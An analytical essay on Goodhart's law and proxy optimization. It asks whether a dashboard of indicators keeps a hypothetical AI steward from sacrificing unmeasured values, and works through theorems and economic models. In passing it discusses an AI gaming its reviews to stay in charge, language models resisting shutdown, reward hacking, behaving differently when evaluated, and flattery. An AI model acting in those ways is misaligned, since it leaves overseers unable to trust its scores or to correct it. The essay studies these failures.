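# Whether many indicators together protect against an optimizer that sacrifices unmeasured values

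## Judging an AI steward by measured indicators

An AI steward is an AI system that people have put in charge of much of civilization, including its hospitals, farms, courts, power grids and laboratories. No such system exists, but it is the extreme case of a question people already face with smaller AI systems and ordinary governments, which is how to tell from what they can measure whether whoever acts for them is serving them well. The question belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, but economists and anthropologists worked on versions of it first, usually because some authority had set a target for a bank or a university.

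Suppose an AI steward has been at work for twenty years. Life expectancy has risen from 73 to 86, median income has doubled, almost every adult can read, and violent deaths have fallen by two thirds. These four figures cannot show whether people gave anything up for these gains, because they would be the same either way. The steward may have looked after everything people care about. Or it may have found the money and labour for clinics and schools by running down things that no office measures, such as people's say in the affairs of their own town, languages with few speakers, or unhurried time with friends.

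Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of a similar situation. A human cares about many attributes of the world but can change it only through a robot, and can describe only some of those attributes to the robot. The robot's only connection to the human's welfare is the score it receives. The human knows that the robot will raise that score, but nothing else about how it will behave.

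### The basic terms

An indicator is a measured quantity that people use to judge how well things are going or to steer them. A dashboard is a set of indicators that people read together, whether or not they combine them into one score. The steward's dashboard has four indicators.

True value is how good a state of the world is, counting everything that matters, measured or not. A proxy is a simpler score that someone optimizes in its place. Neth's examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* include test scores for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. Following Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Neth represents a state of the world as a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature that affects true value. The proxy depends on only *k* of these features, where *k* is smaller than *n*. For the steward, *k* is four and *n* is unknown. A proxy that includes every feature can still be wrong,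 for instance when people know that two things matter but not how much, and give them equal weight.

An unmeasured value is something that matters but doesn't affect any indicator in use. Clean air is partly measured even though none of the steward's four indicators tracks it directly, because if the air gets bad enough, people die younger and life expectancy drops. A language with a few thousand speakers, however, can vanish without changing any of the four. Much of the dispute is about how many of the things people care about are like clean air and how many are like the language.

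One of the central conditions in Neth's argument requires only that some states of the world be better than others. The ranking can have gaps, and "true value" need not come in units. The true value function can also include fairness and justice. Neth does assume that there is a correct way to weigh one person's well-being against another's, because the trouble with proxies arises even if there is one.

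An optimizer is a person, institution or AI system that searches for ways to raise a given score. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its publication count. At first the research gets better. Then the members, who have limited time, start publishing many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

The good years differ from the bad ones in optimization pressure, meaning how hard and how far the optimizer searches. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model pressure as a threshold. A regulator cannot observe the goal *G*, so it permits only those states whose metric *M* is at least *c*. When *c* is low, most states pass. As *c* rises, fewer pass, and those that remain may be unusual. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead model pressure as time, during which the robot improves the proxy step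 by step until it can go no further. In both models, AI makes the problem more pressing. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that these effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, and Neth adds that a system used worldwide does far more damage when its proxy fails than one person could.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for this problem, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown looked worst in the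 measures the authorities had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant this as a humorous throwaway line. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper as the first reference to the law. *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996) extended the law to every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) gave it its best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

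Goodhart says he had only limited observation to go on, but later work gave him some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that Andersen compared several developed economies and found that, in each, the money measure that policy targeted behaved differently from the untargeted measures.

Goodhart's law concerns the link between a measure and a goal, and that link can weaken without harm to the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy and study what happens to the goal as they raise the threshold the metric must pass. In the benign case, the metric loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the goal's expected value stays below the maximum. In the strong case, the goal falls to its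 minimum. The steward's scores could therefore stop being informative without anyone being worse off, though people could no longer tell this from the scores.

### Target and evidence

One way to use indicators is to make them targets, by telling the steward to raise life expectancy, income, literacy and safety. The indicators then become a proxy for what people value, and the steward has no reason to preserve anything they leave out unless doing so improves the scores.

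People can also use the indicators as evidence about a steward that is pursuing something else. They may have trained it on examples of wise and decent conduct, or it may have ended up with aims that nobody fully understands. They then read the dashboard as a doctor reads a thermometer, which is informative because the patient is not trying to be at 37 degrees. Even four indicators can give some evidence that the steward cares about people, since a steward with no such concern would be unlikely to produce long lives, full literacy and safe streets by accident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unmentioned attributes concerns a robot that maximizes the proxy, so it does not apply to a dashboard that people only read.

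When people use indicators to decide which AI stewards to keep, their choices can sacrifice unmeasured values even if no steward is optimizing the scores. Suppose they try out two stewards for ten years in similar provinces. One spends a twentieth of its budget on keeping town councils going, which no indicator records, and the other spends that twentieth on clinics. Neither considers its scores when deciding what to fund. The one that built clinics comes out slightly ahead on life expectancy, so people keep it and put its successors through the same test. After enough rounds, the only stewards left are those that spend nothing on councils, much as if someone had ordered them to raise the four scores and ignore everything else.

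A steward that knows about the review can reach the same result in one round. Whatever its goal, it will probably achieve more of it by staying in charge, and it stays in charge by scoring well. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies its own selection pressure knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. They connect this to Campbell's law, the psychologist Donald Campbell's claim that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

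Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, worked out the size of the distortion in a simple setting. A statistician fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated past data and publishes it. The next group of people want a high prediction, so they alter their own measured features at some cost to themselves. If that cost rises with the square of the alteration, each person alters a feature by its weight in the formula divided by a cost parameter. With a weight of 2 and a cost parameter of 4, the person shifts the feature by 0.5, and the prediction is too high by 1. Doubling the weight doubles the shift to 1 but makes the prediction too high by 4. People therefore manipulate an indicator more when it has a larger weight or costs less to alter.

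Hennessy and Goodhart also show that a statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can work out the inflation in advance and subtract it. Predictions are then as good as they were on honest data, although people still waste effort on manipulation that no longer gains them anything. So, at least in principle, evidence can stay reliable when decisions are based on it. It is harder to see how this would work for a steward, because the reviewers would have to know the costs of manipulation for a system more capable than they are. The people in the model also only falsify the record, whereas a steward could really lengthen lives and pay for it out of the town councils' budget, and an audit of the data would find nothing wrong.

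The reviewers may not be neutral either. Goodhart observes that authorities who set a target often want to show that they met it, and may not act on manipulation they notice so that they can claim success. People who handed civilization to a steward would have an even stronger motive to conclude that the handover was going well.

How far the steward's scores turn from evidence into a target presumably depends on the stakes of each review, how often reviews happen, and whether the steward can work out which indicators people are watching. People could keep the scores as pure evidence by promising never to act on them, but then there would be little point in collecting them.

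### Two opposed claims and two further answers

One side claims that no finite list of indicators is safe to optimize. Whatever the list leaves out competes with the listed things for land, labour and attention, so a strong enough optimizer pushes it towards the lowest level it can reach. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that an optimizer whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Lengthening the list helps only with the things added to it, and Neth notes that a set of proxies can miss what nobody is able to measure. On this view, good scores on four indicators, or even forty, should give the people in the example little comfort.

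The opposing claim is that four indicators are too few, and that if a dashboard also covered freedom, trust, loneliness, the use of time, local self-government and the number of living languages, it would be difficult to seriously harm anything people care about without some figure moving. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxy metrics for the same goal could ease Goodhart's law, because their separate errors partly cancel. Hennessy and Goodhart find that averaging several prediction models reduces what people spend on manipulation, especially when the models differ widely. Both points favour using more indicators, but they concern measures that are noisy or easy to game. Averaging cannot restore something that every measure leaves out.

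A third answer accepts that every list of indicators is incomplete and relies on people to keep updating it. When they notice that town councils are dying, they add councils to the steward's goals, and later they add whatever declines next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model, a human who updates the proxy at regular intervals can gain from the robot's work even under adversarial assumptions about its behavior. Neth objects that this method requires people to measure each feature when its turn comes and to know how much true value depends on it, which they could not do when they settled for a proxy.

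The remaining answer is to restrain the optimizer rather than improve the indicators. Neth considers a version in which an AI system pursues the best available proxy until people notice that life is getting worse, then they stop it and look for a better proxy. People don't have to measure true value for this to work, but they do have to be able to tell whether life is getting better or worse. The AI must also let them switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of that is role-play.

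## The argument that any incomplete set of indicators fails

### Russell's remark and Yudkowsky's claim

Neth quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that variables outside the objective often end up at extremes. The quotation comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell 2014), his comment in a November 2014 debate on the website Edge about whether people should fear AI. Russell added that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very bad. He compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

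Suppose a computer controls a valley's irrigation and is scored on the size of the wheat harvest, but not on the depth of the river. Each extra litre of river water adds a little wheat, so the computer keeps taking water until the river is dry or the crops can use no more. If the river water were slightly salty and bad for wheat, the computer would leave the river full. Russell's "often" allows for cases like this, where the extreme, a full river, is harmless.

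The debate was about *The Myth Of AI*, an essay in which another computer scientist, Lanier (2014), argued that fear of AI is a kind of religious mythology and that the real danger lies in actuators, the devices through which software acts on the physical world. He thought it made little difference whether an algorithm or a group of teenagers controlled a swarm of killer drones. Russell thought the danger came from the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means how well the results score on the designer's specified objective. This can go wrong even if the system has no malice or consciousness. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, presented Russell's comment as a description of its own position. An AI steward would worry both men, since it would make very good decisions and control most of the actuators.

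Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already made a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that losing one value can destroy all the rest ("A single blow and all value shatters"), though he allows that some losses would not. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

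In Russell's example, the river runs dry because its water is useful for growing wheat. Yudkowsky's worry would apply even without competition for resources. He thinks valuable things exist because someone who values them works to bring them about, so if whoever controls the future doesn't want variety, there will be little of it. He expects most optimizers to try new things only as long as doing so improves their results, and then to repeat the best option they have found.

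The essay contains little argument for this. Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on about three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and he states the conclusion without giving that defence. His examples concern the goals of a mind that shapes the whole future, so they apply to a dashboard only if the steward is trying to maximize it.

*Complexity of value*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, compares a nearly complete set of values to a nearly correct phone number. Someone who dials nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90% similar to their friend. But the comparison assumes what it is meant to show, that leaving out one value ruins the result. One wrong digit ruins a phone call, but a meal can still be worth eating without salt. To find out whether a list of indicators is more like the phone number or the meal, one has to specify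 how the things people value trade off against each other.

### A model with a limited budget

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of the human and the robot, true value, *U*, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

People can't have unlimited amounts of everything, so the model also contains a constraint function, *C*, which rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if *C* is zero or less, so raising any attribute uses up some of what is effectively a shared budget of land, labour and attention. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

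The proxy omits at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes. The robot always stays within the budget, and in the long run it raises the proxy to the highest value the budget allows. The model doesn't specify the robot's methods, so the results hold for any optimizer that eventually reaches this maximum, however inefficient it is.

One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, welcomed it as a formal version of Russell's sentence. Another objected that no existing system could perform arbitrary tasks as the model requires, and doubted that a fixed list of numbers can capture human preferences. The limits of existing systems don't matter much for an AI steward, which by definition has very general powers. The doubt about preferences does matter, because the model assumes that every comparison between values has an answer,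 and people may have no settled view on how much literacy is worth how much friendship.

### Why the unmeasured attributes fall

According to Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that people left out of the proxy is at its minimum in that state.

To see why, suppose the steward has settled on a state in which small languages are still above their floor. Keeping a language alive takes teachers and school hours, so cutting this effort slightly frees some of the budget. If the steward spends that money on clinics, life expectancy goes up a little. Nothing else in the proxy has changed, so the score is now higher. But the steward settles only on a state with the highest possible score, so it can't have settled on this one. The same reasoning works for any unmeasured attribute above its floor, because every attribute uses some of the budget.

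The proof doesn't depend on how many indicators there are or on how much people value what is left unmeasured. If people cared about 401 things and measured 400 of them, the steward would still have a reason to cut the unmeasured one as far as it could. People could love their languages more than anything on the dashboard, and the languages would still end up at the floor, because the steward weighs their cost only against the score.

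One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought that the conclusion came mostly from the assumptions. As the reviewer paraphrased it, if going further in some direction always increases what the agent can get in the directions it cares about, the agent will go as far as it can. That is nearly true by definition, but some real attributes may not behave like this. If neighbours who trust each other need fewer police, then reducing trust makes safety more expensive. An agent with a target for safety would maintain trust up to the point where any more would cost more than it saved on policing. People might want much more trust than that, but they would get more than the minimum.

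The argument also requires the proxy to keep rising as the measured things improve. Literacy can't exceed 100%, so once everyone can read, the steward gains nothing by taking an hour from a small language to teach reading. If every indicator had a ceiling and the steward reached them all, it would have no reason to cut anything else. But the argument still applies if even one indicator, such as income, has no obvious ceiling, because the steward can put whatever resources it frees into raising that one.

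### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 is about where the attributes end up. Even if it holds, people might be better off overall, for example if the gains in health outweighed the loss of the languages. Theorem 2 is about true value itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u*-costly if it is certain to bring true value down to *u* or lower in the long run. Suppose that for every *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set. Then, by Theorem 2, for any *u*, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a number *B* such that optimization is *u*-costly if the lowest value that attribute can take is below *B*. The converse also holds, so this result requires the compactness condition.

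A set of points is compact if it contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The set of acceptable states contains its boundary because *U* and *C* are continuous. It must also not stretch to infinity, which means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. People may accept less of one thing in return for more of another, but only up to a limit.

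A small example, not from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, shows why the compactness condition matters. Suppose there are only two attributes, one of them measured, and their sum can be at most 10. If true value is also their sum, then 1,000 units of the measured attribute and −990 of the other are worth 10, the same as five of each. The states worth 10 extend without limit, so the compactness condition fails, and a robot that maximizes the measured attribute does no harm however far it goes.

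Now suppose that each attribute contributes 1 − 2^(−*s*) to true value, where *s* is its amount, so that each extra unit adds half as much as the one before. Five of each is worth 1.94. If the unmeasured attribute has a floor of 0, the robot ends with 10 of the measured attribute and none of the unmeasured one, which is worth about 1. If the floor is −3, it ends with 13 and −3, worth about −6. If the floor is −10, it ends with 20 and −10, worth about −1,022. The last ten units of the measured attribute add almost nothing to true value, while each unit removed from the unmeasured attribute subtracts twice as much as the one before.

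The proof of Theorem 2 extends the reasoning about languages and clinics. The set of possible states worth at least *u* is compact, so one of its members has the highest proxy score. If an unmeasured attribute is above its minimum in that state, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. This raises the score, so the new state must be outside the set, and since it is a possible state, it must be worth less than *u*. A robot that keeps raising the score will eventually exceed the highest score in the set, and every state it reaches after that will be worth less than *u*.

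Conversely, if compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy and a route along which the robot raises the score as far as possible while true value keeps returning to at least *u*. This shows only that some proxy and some route avoid the guaranteed loss. A different proxy or route could still lead to a bad outcome.

They also give sufficient conditions for compactness, based on the sensitivity of each attribute. Sensitivity is how much true value changes when one unit of the budget goes into the attribute, or (∂*U*/∂*s*)/(∂*C*/∂*s*). Compactness holds if the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero, if each attribute adds to value and to cost separately from the others, and if the cost of another unit never drops below some fixed positive amount. The first condition looks reasonable for many things people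 want, because diminishing returns are common. The second is harder to accept, since money is worth more to people who have the time and freedom to spend it. Compactness can also hold without these conditions. Neth criticizes the compactness condition itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's published paper lists the condition on the floor as one of two key criteria. The commentary in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to a version of the paper with a longer title, names only compactness, although the theorem printed there includes both. The floor condition matters because *B* depends on *u*. For any terrible outcome, there is a floor low enough to guarantee it, but a world whose floors are already fixed may have no such guarantee. The phrase "arbitrarily worse off" in the paper's introduction is accurate only if at least one unmeasured attribute can fall as far as it needs to.

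Some attributes plausibly can't fall very far. For example, a town can lose its council only once. Physical pain and fear of one's neighbours seem able to get much worse. So a dashboard that leaves out pain is more dangerous than one that leaves out councils, even if people currently think about the two equally often.

### An example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends posts to the users of a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on screen space and users' attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the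 system optimizes this proxy, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

They start with a simple ranking, such as newest first, under which diversity and well-being are high. The rest of the example uses illustrative numbers that are not theirs. Revenue and engagement quality each start at 3, diversity and well-being each start at 6, and none can fall below 0. This starting point has a total value of 18 and uses 90 of the 100 units of budget. The robot maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement quality. By assumption, it raises both equally, using the unused budget first and then taking equally from diversity and well-being.

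| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value rises and then falls because an attribute's sensitivity, the amount one more unit of budget adds to it, shrinks as the attribute grows. Cost is the square of the amount, so the sensitivity at level *s* is 1/(2*s*). At the start, a unit of budget adds 1/6 to true value if it goes to revenue and 1/12 if it goes to well-being, so moving budget from well-being to revenue helps. When all four attributes are at 5, moving it makes no difference. By the time revenue reaches 6.68 and well-being has dropped to 2.32, a unit of budget would add nearly three times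 as much to true value in well-being as in revenue, but the robot is still moving budget to revenue.

The value of the final state depends on how many attributes the proxy includes. If the designers measure one attribute, the robot puts the whole budget into it and the final state is worth 10. The final state is worth 14.1 if they measure two attributes and 17.3 if they measure three. The robot stops at the best state, worth 20, only if they measure all four. So even with three of the four measured, the users end up worse off than they were before the robot began optimizing.

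That last comparison depends on how good the start was, and a start of 18 out of a possible 20 leaves little room for improvement. If revenue and engagement quality had begun at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, the start would have been worth 16, and a proxy with three attributes would have left people slightly better off. Someone who favours broad dashboards could also point out that 17.3 is 87% of the best possible result, and that each added indicator improved the final result.

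The example is also milder than Theorem 2 might suggest. Squares are never negative, so pushing well-being below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. The robot would therefore stop at zero even if well-being could go lower. Whatever the designers leave out, true value in this example is at least 10 when the robot finishes. The example illustrates overoptimization well but can't illustrate unlimited loss, which requires an attribute that keeps freeing resources as it gets worse, as in the case with the floor of −10.

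### Speed and severity

Theorem 2 describes what happens as time goes to infinity, but it gives no rate. The model doesn't specify the robot's speed, so a steward might take ten years or ten thousand to pass the best point. People could live their whole lives while pursuing the proxy is still making things better. They couldn't tell from the score when this had stopped, because the score keeps rising after true value peaks. In the table, the score is 10 at that peak and goes on rising to 14.1.

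Much of the loss in the example also comes late. After true value returns to its starting level of 18, it drops to 14.1 by the end, while the proxy gains only about 6%. A robot that stopped slightly early would do far less damage than one that fully maximized the proxy. Theorems about complete optimization don't establish how close to complete a real optimizer would get.

Driving an unmeasured value to its minimum also doesn't have to be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the result of Theorem 1 "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". People may like the look of gas street lamps a little and still be right to spend nothing on them if the money does more good elsewhere. Leaving gas lamps out of the dashboard then does no harm, because a perfect list would have led to the same outcome.

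The model's budget is fixed, but people would presumably want an AI steward partly because it could produce more of everything. If the steward raised the budget in the example from 100 to 400 and then optimized only revenue and engagement quality, the final state would be worth 28.3. Diversity and well-being would still be at zero, and a state worth 40 would have been possible, but by this measure people would be much better off than at the start, when the state was worth 18. Whether growth can make up for the loss depends on how low the floors are and whether more revenue can compensate for having no community at all.

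In the example it can, because true value is a sum. If true value were the product of the four attributes, the start would be worth 324 and the best state within the original budget 625. With only three of the four measured, the end would be worth 0, even with a budget of 400 or 4 million. Yudkowsky has something close to this in mind, a future in which the loss of one value makes all the others worthless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't show whether human values are more like a sum or a product.

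## Agents that partly share our values still neglect what is not measured

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cares only about its score, so everything outside the proxy falls to its minimum. People who work for others usually care about more than what they are scored on. Most teachers want their pupils to learn, whatever the pay scheme rewards, and an AI steward trained on examples of decent conduct might care somewhat about town councils even if no indicator covers them. Economists have long studied what happens to unmeasured work when the worker has some goodwill.

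### Teachers and builders

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to drill what the tests covered. The standard economic models of the time could not represent this objection because they gave a worker only one task.

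In their model, a principal wants work done and an agent divides effort among several tasks. The principal sees noisy signals of some tasks and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of the signal. Suppose the agent's burden depends only on total hours worked. A teacher who moves an hour from essay writing to test practice then works no longer and earns a little more, so any bonus on test scores leads the teacher to put all effort into the tests.

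A principal can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second way is available. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore advise weaker incentives on a measured task the harder it is to measure the tasks that compete with it. But if the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, the principal has more reason to reward the measured task.

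In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worth nothing if the builder neglects these entirely. The economists prove that the best contract of this type is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This depends on their assumption that people enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only to go beyond it. Up to that point, a builder on a fixed fee doesn't care how the hours are divided, so is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks. Weakening an AI steward's incentives would gain little unless it follows people's wishes when no reward depends on it.

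They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker has strong incentives to do the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. One AI system could run the clinics and be judged on life expectancy, while another, which nobody scores, looks after councils and languages. Both would still draw on the same budget, so people would have to decide how much each gets.

Some evidence fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit incentives on sales or profit. Their explanation is that strong short-term incentives would lead employed managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. In a survey of the field, Prendergast (1999) predicts that employers will typically not use explicit performance contracts for complex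 jobs, which presumably include running a civilization.

A measure can also mislead when it covers the right kind of work. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) showed that contracts based on something other than the principal's own objective generally fail to produce the best effort, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. The loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective. For example, a repair crew paid the same fee for each power line it fixes will work no harder on the line to a hospital in a blizzard than on the line to an empty barn in June. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) calls this fault distortion and distinguishes it from risk.

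### An agent with mixed motives

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint from March 2026, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI. Reward hacking means getting high scores by exploiting gaps in an evaluation without doing what people wanted. Wang and Huang start from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny:

- The quality of the work has *N* dimensions, where *N* is at least two.
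- The evaluation covers only *K* of them, and *K* is smaller than *N*.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite budget of effort.
- When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

Their main result uses only the first four.

True value is a weighted sum of the qualities, where the weight *w* is how much people care about each dimension. More effort on a dimension raises its quality, with diminishing returns. The agent acts as if it were maximizing a similar sum with different weights. Its weight on a measured dimension is λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *r* is the weight the evaluation gives that dimension. Its weight on an unmeasured dimension is (1 − λ)*w*.

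Wang and Huang call λ, a number between 0 and 1, the alignment gap. An agent with λ near 0 acts on people's values, and one with λ near 1 acts on the score, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot. They claim only that an AI system's behavior can fit such a formula, not that the system contains one. They propose estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves when it is being evaluated and when it isn't.

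According to Proposition 1, if λ is above 0 and the evaluation misses anything, no unmeasured dimension gets more effort than it ideally would, and each gets strictly less if it receives some effort under both the ideal and the actual allocation. True value is therefore lower than it could have been. The agent's weight on each unmeasured dimension is 1 − λ times the true weight, and this multiple is higher for every measured dimension. Only the proportions between weights affect how an agent splits a fixed budget, so unmeasured dimensions lose effort to measured ones.

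Wang and Huang therefore call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But the proposition shows only that the outcome falls short of the best possible one. The outcome could still be very good, and the size of the shortfall depends on the parameter values.

### How much the unmeasured thing loses

Suppose that output on each dimension is the square root of effort, all true weights and reward weights are 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weight is then 1 on each measured dimension and 0.5 on each unmeasured one. With square-root output, the best effort on a dimension is proportional to the square of its weight, so an unmeasured dimension gets a quarter of the effort that a measured one gets.

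If people value three things and measure two, the unmeasured one gets 0.25/2.25, or 11% of the effort, which is a third of the ideal 33%. If they value 100 things and measure 99, the unmeasured one gets 0.25/99.25, or 0.25% of the effort, which is about a quarter of the ideal 1%. The table shows what happens as people measure more of 100 things.

| Things measured | Effort on each unmeasured thing, relative to ideal | True value, relative to the best possible |
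|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 77% | 96.5% |
| 33 | 50% | 94.3% |
| 50 | 40% | 94.9% |
| 90 | 27% | 98.8% |
| 99 | 25% | 99.9% |

Each new indicator reduces the number of unmeasured things but leaves those that remain slightly worse off, because more effort now goes to the newly measured thing. If small languages are unmeasured, someone who cares mainly about them has no reason to welcome an indicator for air quality. Overall, though, people lose almost nothing when 99 of 100 things are measured, partly because true value is a sum in which no single item counts for much.

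Even the neglected thing does tolerably well. Because output grows with the square root of effort, a quarter of the ideal effort produces half of the ideal output, so a language in this position would have some teachers, but too few. As λ rises, the one unmeasured thing gets less effort. It gets about 1% of its ideal effort at λ = 0.9, and this falls to zero as λ approaches 1, as in Theorem 1.

The example also quantifies Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice. With λ still at 0.5 and 99 things measured, if the reviewers reward every indicator ten times as strongly (*r* = 10), the unmeasured thing gets less than 1% of its ideal effort. If they reward every indicator a tenth as strongly (*r* = 0.1), it gets 83%.

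If output is the square root of effort, the agent never completely abandons the unmeasured thing, because the first bit of effort on anything is extremely productive. Suppose instead that output is log(1 + effort), and an agent with one unit of effort serves three things, two of them measured. It puts half a unit into each measured thing, and a little more effort there is still worth 0.67 per unit to it. The first bit of effort on the unmeasured thing is worth only 0.5 per unit, so that thing gets nothing. If the agent has three units of effort, the unmeasured thing gets 0.2 of a unit, though one unit would be ideal. Wang and Huang allow for complete abandonment and think it strengthens their conclusion.

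### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio of the agent's weight, *r*, to the true weight, *w*, the distortion index. They consider it their main addition to the older economics, because employers can't observe a worker's motives but engineers can inspect a reward model. A reward model is the learned program that scores an AI system's outputs during training. Engineers could calculate *r* by differentiating the reward model, estimate *w* by asking experts or users, and then predict before deployment which qualities the system will overdo. For example, if human raters can't tell correct but uncomfortable answers from wrong but pleasing ones, the reward model will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the system will flatter people.

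Wang and Huang wrongly state that a measured dimension with an index above 1 gets more than its ideal effort. Whether it does depends on the other indexes. In the square-root example, with three dimensions and reward weights of 9 and 1.2 on the two measured ones, the second measured dimension has an index of 1.1. It still gets under 5% of the effort instead of the ideal third, because the first has an index of 5. The index can show which dimensions will lose out relative to others.

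The index is also least useful for unmeasured values, the subject of this dispute. Every unmeasured dimension has the same index, 1 − λ, so people can't use it to decide which omission to fix first. They can also calculate it only for qualities they have thought to list.

Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a modified version of Wang and Huang's index. The modified index takes a list of qualities and a set of test questions, and estimates how well the questions cover each quality. A high value means that a quality is poorly covered, whereas in Wang and Huang's version unmeasured qualities have the lowest values. None of the experiments Nadaf lists test whether the index predicts what AI systems neglect.

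### Whether coverage falls towards zero

Wang and Huang's second proposition uses the fifth axiom. They assume that *T* tools create at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 quality dimensions, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact, because each tool can go wrong alone and each interacting pair can go wrong in combination. Adding a tool takes little effort, but checking it against all the existing tools takes more with every addition. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions evaluated falls towards zero.

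For example, suppose every pair of tools interacts, so that each tool and each pair adds one dimension, and people can check five dimensions per tool. With 10 tools they cover 50 of 55 dimensions, or 91%. With 100 tools they cover 500 of 5,050, or 10%, and with 1,000 tools they cover about 1%.

This depends on α staying constant as tools are added. Wang and Huang defend that assumption by ruling out α = 0, since tools that never interact would be no better together than apart. But α could stay above 0 and still shrink as tools are added. If each tool interacts with ten others, however many there are, then there are six dimensions per tool, one for the tool itself and five for its share of the pairs. Checking five of the six covers 83% at any scale. For example, a steward's irrigation tools may interact with its farming tools but hardly at all with its tools for scheduling court cases.

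Wang and Huang acknowledge that *N* depends on how an analyst divides up quality, and say their results need only *K* to be smaller than *N*. That is true of Proposition 1, but the coverage ratio changes completely if someone counts "the tools work well together" as one quality instead of several thousand. The ratio also gives a trivial interaction the same weight as a vital one.

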